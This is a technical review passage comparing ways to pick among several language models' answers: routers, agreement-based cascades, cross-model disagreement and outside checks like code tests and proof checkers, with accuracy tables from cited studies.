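| The question's text | Router | The text gives few clues about which model will succeed |
| Agreement among one model's samples | Cascade | A model can repeat the same mistake |
| Disagreement between models | Warning flag | Models share some mistakes, and some questions have many valid answers |
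| An outside check | Running tests, checking a proof | Few tasks have a reliable check |

### Answer counts

A vote discards a right answer that is in the minority. In the earlier example of a model that gives a wrong answer more often than the right one, five samples included the right answer 92% of the time, but the vote returned it only 39% of the time.

The same thing happens with real models. Jourlin drew three samples from Phi-4 on each of 500 HotpotQA questions. At least one sample was right on 56.8% of the questions, but voting among the samples gave the right answer on only 48.2%. So on 43 questions, Phi-4 produced the right answer but it lost the vote.

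A better way of counting could not have recovered those answers. When two of three answers match, the counts are the same whether the pair or the third answer is right, so a selector needs other information to tell the two cases apart.

### The question's text

A router picks a model before any model has answered, so it needs only one call per question. Chen tested four routers on the pool of 15 models and the mix of mostly easy questions described earlier, where the oracle gain was 4.4 points.

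| Router | Share of oracle gain recovered |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the question's words and subject | 9% |
| Decision trees that predict whether each model will be right | −9% |
| Classifier that predicts the best model directly | −127% |
| GPT-5-mini, given a summary of each model's strengths | 0% |

The logistic regression scored 90.6% on questions it had not trained on, half a point more than the best single model. The direct classifier's −127% corresponds to a loss of five to six points. GPT-5-mini recovered none of the gain because it picked the best single model for every question.

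These results are very imprecise. The mix had 480 questions, so the entire oracle gain came from about 21 of them. The 95% interval for the logistic regression runs from −67% to 50%, so a router of this kind might recover half of the gain. A few hundred questions are also very little training data for a router that chooses between 15 models. Chen could not train routers on the pool of 67 models or on GPQA, where the oracle gain was 15.4 points, because the saved data did not include the questions.

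Larger studies also find that routers recover a small part of the oracle's gain. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives average scores from LLMRouterBench, which covers 21 datasets. The best single model scored 68.0, the best router 71.9 and the oracle 91.6, so the best router recovered about 17% of the gain. One of the listed routers scored 61.3, below the best single model.

In the same list, picking the best model for each dataset with hindsight would score 73.1. A router could therefore recover at most 22% of the gain by recognising the type of question. The remaining 78% depends on knowing which model will succeed on a particular question, and some of that is luck that no router could predict. Li and colleagues, who built LLMRouterBench, attribute most of the gap to routers failing to identify the models that would have been right.

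Lu and colleagues tested 21 routers and found that they reached similar accuracies, far below the oracle's. They then gave eight of the routers more training data and larger text encoders (which turn a question into numbers), and trained each system as a whole, but accuracy rose by only 1.24 points on average. They suggest that a router may have to see part of a model's attempt, because a question that looks easy can still be hard for a particular model.

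### Agreement among one model's samples

A cascade can use this kind of evidence by calling a second model only if the first model's samples disagree too much. If the cascade reroutes a share r of the questions, its accuracy is

first model's accuracy + r × (second model's accuracy on those questions − first model's accuracy on them).

Agreement therefore helps if it identifies questions on which the second model has a large advantage. In a test by Chen, the first model was GPT-5-nano, which scored 74.8% with a vote over five samples, and the second was Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 92.1%. On questions not used to set the threshold, the cascade was 11.4 points more accurate than a random mix of the two models at the same cost. When Chen added noise until the agreement score was almost uninformative, the advantage over random mixing fell from 12.1 points to 1.2. The cascade saves money in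 this case because it reaches accuracies between those of the two models with fewer calls to the expensive one.

Jourlin's cascade first drew five samples from Phi-4. If at least four answers agreed, the system returned that answer. If two or three agreed, it drew five samples from GPT-OSS-20B. If no two agreed, it was supposed to mark the question as uncertain, but the reported counts suggest that it sent these questions to GPT-OSS-20B as well. In total, 45.4% of the questions went to the second model.

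| System | Accuracy on 500 HotpotQA questions |
|---|---|
| Phi-4, vote over five samples | 49.6% |
| Rerouting 45% of questions at random | 52.4% |
| Rerouting by agreement | 55.2% |
| Oracle over one answer from each model | 58.8% |
| Oracle over the cascade's own samples | 65.8% |

Rerouting by agreement beat random rerouting by 2.8 points, so agreement was clearly informative. Two repeats of the cascade scored 54.6% and 55.2%. Most of the improvement came from questions on which Phi-4's five answers varied most. Rerouting added nine right answers on the 59 questions where all five answers differed, 15 on the 90 where only two matched, and only four on the 78 where three matched.

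Jourlin reports that the cascade closed 61% of the gap between Phi-4 and the 58.8% oracle. But the cascade draws up to ten samples per question and could in principle reach 65.8%, so the oracle is not its upper limit. The cascade closed about 35% of the gap between Phi-4 and that higher figure.

Starting with Phi-4 matters more. Random rerouting replaced 45% of Phi-4's answers and raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so GPT-OSS-20B must be about six points more accurate than Phi-4, at roughly 56%. The cascade was therefore no more accurate than GPT-OSS-20B alone, and it recovered none of the oracle gain as defined here. It also drew about 7.3 samples per question, while GPT-OSS-20B alone would have needed five. The cascade would save money only if calls to Phi-4 were much cheaper than calls to GPT-OSS-20B.

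### The agreement paradox

Jourlin also reports an "agreement paradox", in which strong agreement among samples is a sign of error. The evidence comes from GPT-OSS-20B's answers to the 181 hard questions used in the oracle experiment.

| Share of the five samples that agree | Questions | Vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 84 | 21.4% |
| 40% to under 80% | 74 | 31.1% |
| Under 40% | 23 | 4.3% |

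The first two rows have 18 right answers out of 84 and 23 out of 74. If agreement made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in six.

The way Jourlin chose the questions could also produce such a pattern. Keeping only questions that a smaller model got wrong removes most of the easy ones, on which good models agree and are right. Suppose a model agrees strongly with itself on 300 questions and gets 240 (80%) right, and agrees moderately on 100 and gets 50 (50%) right. If the smaller model can answer 216 of the 240, 25 of the 50 and none of the others, removing the questions it can answer leaves 24 right answers out of 84 (29%) with strong agreement and 25 out of 75 (33%) with moderate agreement.

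On the full set of 500 questions, rerouting those with low agreement beat rerouting questions at random, so answers with higher agreement must have been correct more often. But a threshold on agreement still fails to catch questions on which a model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding measured agreement among 50 samples per question from the GPT-4.1 family. Votes with higher agreement tended to be more accurate in all twelve combinations of model, prompt style and test, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. The table gives the results for GPQA Diamond, with ranges covering three separate sets of runs.

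| Model | Votes with at least 80% agreement | Of those, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59–67% | 36–43% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most often but was no more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini. Its overall accuracy was 48%. Its votes were right about 52% of the time when agreement was high and about 35% when it was not. Even 52% is far too low for a system to accept those answers automatically.

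Some of the agreement came from an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of them, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1.

Ding also simulated a cascade that moved from cheaper to more expensive GPT-4.1 models when agreement was low. Its best accuracy was 36%, compared with 34% for random routing, 40% for always using GPT-4.1-mini, and 44% for an oracle. The cascade failed because it sent hard questions to GPT-4.1, which scored 33% on this set. Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A rule that stopped once the answers agreed used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate.

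The strength of agreement as a signal varies a lot between models. In a small test of three Claude models on 48 GPQA questions, high-agreement votes were wrong 20% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Zhang and colleagues call agreement "graded evidence, not certification". They measure its strength as the probability that a right vote has higher agreement than a wrong one, and found values from 0.61 to 0.85, where 0.5 would be useless.

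Agreement among samples helps less when a model nearly always gives the same answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the admission test for US law schools. On 1,037 questions, voting over five samples corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made no correct answer wrong, a gain of 1.7 percentage points. On a separate test of 77 questions, GPT-5 scored 97.4% with or without voting. The paper reports that on the few questions the strongest models missed, they gave the same wrong answer in all five samples, and no agreement threshold can catch such an error.

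### Disagreement between models

A second model might catch such an error by giving a different answer. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, a paper at ICLR, tested this on ten tasks with longer answers, including question answering, translation and summarising. A program rated how similar two answers were in meaning, and they calculated

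own disagreement = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total disagreement = 1 − average similarity between its answers and those of a group of models

cross-model disagreement = total disagreement − own disagreement.

Suppose a model always gives the same answer, but only a quarter of the group's answers match it. If matching answers have a similarity of 1 and the others 0, the model's own disagreement is 0 and total disagreement is 0.75, all of it cross-model disagreement.

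Hamidieh and colleagues measured the probability that a wrong answer had a higher disagreement score than a right one. Each side of the comparison used ten answers, either ten from one model or two from each of five models with seven to nine billion parameters. Averaged over the five models, this probability was higher with total disagreement than with own disagreement on every task, by 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.13 on translation from German. Results were similar for older commercial models on a set of factual questions, where the probability rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

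Disagreement between models was most useful where self-agreement fails to distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, different models still disagreed clearly more on the wrong answers than on the right ones.

However, a warning only lets a system decline to answer or ask a person. When the system answered only the 80% of HotpotQA questions with the lowest disagreement, its accuracy was 69.2% using total disagreement and 66.2% using the model's own disagreement. To recover any of the oracle gain, the system would still have to find better answers to the questions it flagged.

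Across the tasks, disagreement between models was a worse guide to errors where the oracle gain was larger (a correlation of −0.72). When models have different strengths, a model that is right often disagrees with others that are wrong. Disagreement works best as a signal when models agree on right answers and give different wrong ones, but then the oracle gain is usually small. The signal was also weak for summaries, since good summaries of the same text can differ.

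When two models give the same wrong answer, comparing their answers does not reveal the error. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 15 GPQA questions that both missed, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so on 10 of 14.

### Running code and checking proofs

An outside check tests each answer directly, regardless of how many models gave it. If the check accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, a system can test the collected answers until one passes. It succeeds whenever at least one answer is right, so its accuracy equals the oracle's. In the five-sample example above, accuracy would rise from 39% to 92%.

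A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, comes close to this ideal because it accepts only valid proofs. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original question. Tests of computer code are less reliable, because a faulty program passes if the tests leave out the inputs on which it fails. Reward models can also score answers, but *LLMs as a Jury* points out that they need labelled data and often work poorly on new kinds of questions.

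Even rare mistakes by the check matter on hard questions. Suppose a model's answer is right with probability p, and the check accepts right answers with probability s and wrong answers with probability f. If the system keeps sampling until the check accepts an answer, that answer is right with probability

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

With s = 1 and f = 5%, the accepted answer is right 93% of the time if p is 40%, but only 17% of the time if p is 1%. More samples do not raise these rates, because they also give wrong answers more chances to pass. If f is zero, the accepted answer is always right, however small p is. So drawing many samples on a hard problem helps much more with a proof checker than with an incomplete set of tests.

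In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2026) studied a system that can test only some of its candidate programs. Ten models from five families, with roughly 7 to 16 billion parameters, each wrote ten candidates per problem. The researchers then used a rule to pick ten of the 100 candidates for testing, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of them passed all the tests. The problems came from HumanEval-Java and Defects4J, which contain faulty Java code to repair, and LiveCodeBench, which contains programming contest problems.

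They compared several rules. The consensus rule picks the candidates most similar to all the others. The diversity rule starts with the most and least typical candidates, then repeatedly adds the one that differs most from those already picked. In the table, both use CodeBLEU, which measures how similar two programs are in wording and structure.

| Problems solved | HumanEval-Java | Defects4J | LiveCodeBench |
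|---|---|---|---|
| Total problems | 164 | 525 | 454 |
| Best single model, ten candidates | 122 | 112 | 155 |
| Consensus rule | 69 | 25 | 103 |
| First candidate from each model | 123 | 97 | 169 |
| Diversity rule | 127 | 164 | 160 |
| Oracle, all 100 candidates | 141 | 205 | 185 |
| Share of oracle gain recovered by diversity rule | 26% | 56% | 17% |

On Defects4J, the oracle solved 83% more problems than the best single model. Even weak models contributed. CodeLlama-13B repaired only 47 of the faults, but five of those were faults that none of the four larger models could repair.

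The consensus rule did far worse than the best single model on all three tests. Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues call this the "popularity trap", because models often write similar programs with the same mistake. Consensus also suits the task poorly. One passing program is enough, so ten near-copies of a program are little more likely to succeed than a single copy, even if the popular program is often right. Each model's candidates were probably very alike to begin with, because the researchers searched for the most likely programs instead of sampling randomly. The failure is therefore not direct evidence about majority votes, which return only one answer.

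Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues report that diversity-based selection reaches up to 95% of the ensemble's potential, meaning all the problems that the oracle solves, including those that the best single model already solves. On HumanEval-Java with only the five smaller models, versions of the diversity rule solved 125 to 129 of the oracle's 132 problems. The best small model alone solved 110, so the rule recovered 68% to 86% of the oracle's gain over that model. With all ten models on Defects4J, the rule reached only 80% of the potential. On LiveCodeBench, taking one candidate from each model worked better than the diversity rule.

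All of these figures rely on the tests for the final choice among ten candidates, so none is the accuracy of a single answer. The same tests determine whether a problem counts as solved, so a faulty program that passes them raises the score.

Diversity-based selection also worked for pairs of models, with every pair beating its better member on all three tests. Taking five candidates from each model instead solved fewer problems than the better model alone in 17 of the 45 possible pairs on Defects4J.

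These comparisons do not show how much of the gain comes from using different models, because the full ensemble chose from 100 candidates and each pair from 20, while the single model had only ten. A fairer comparison would draw 100 varied samples from the best model, apply the same diversity rule and test ten of them.
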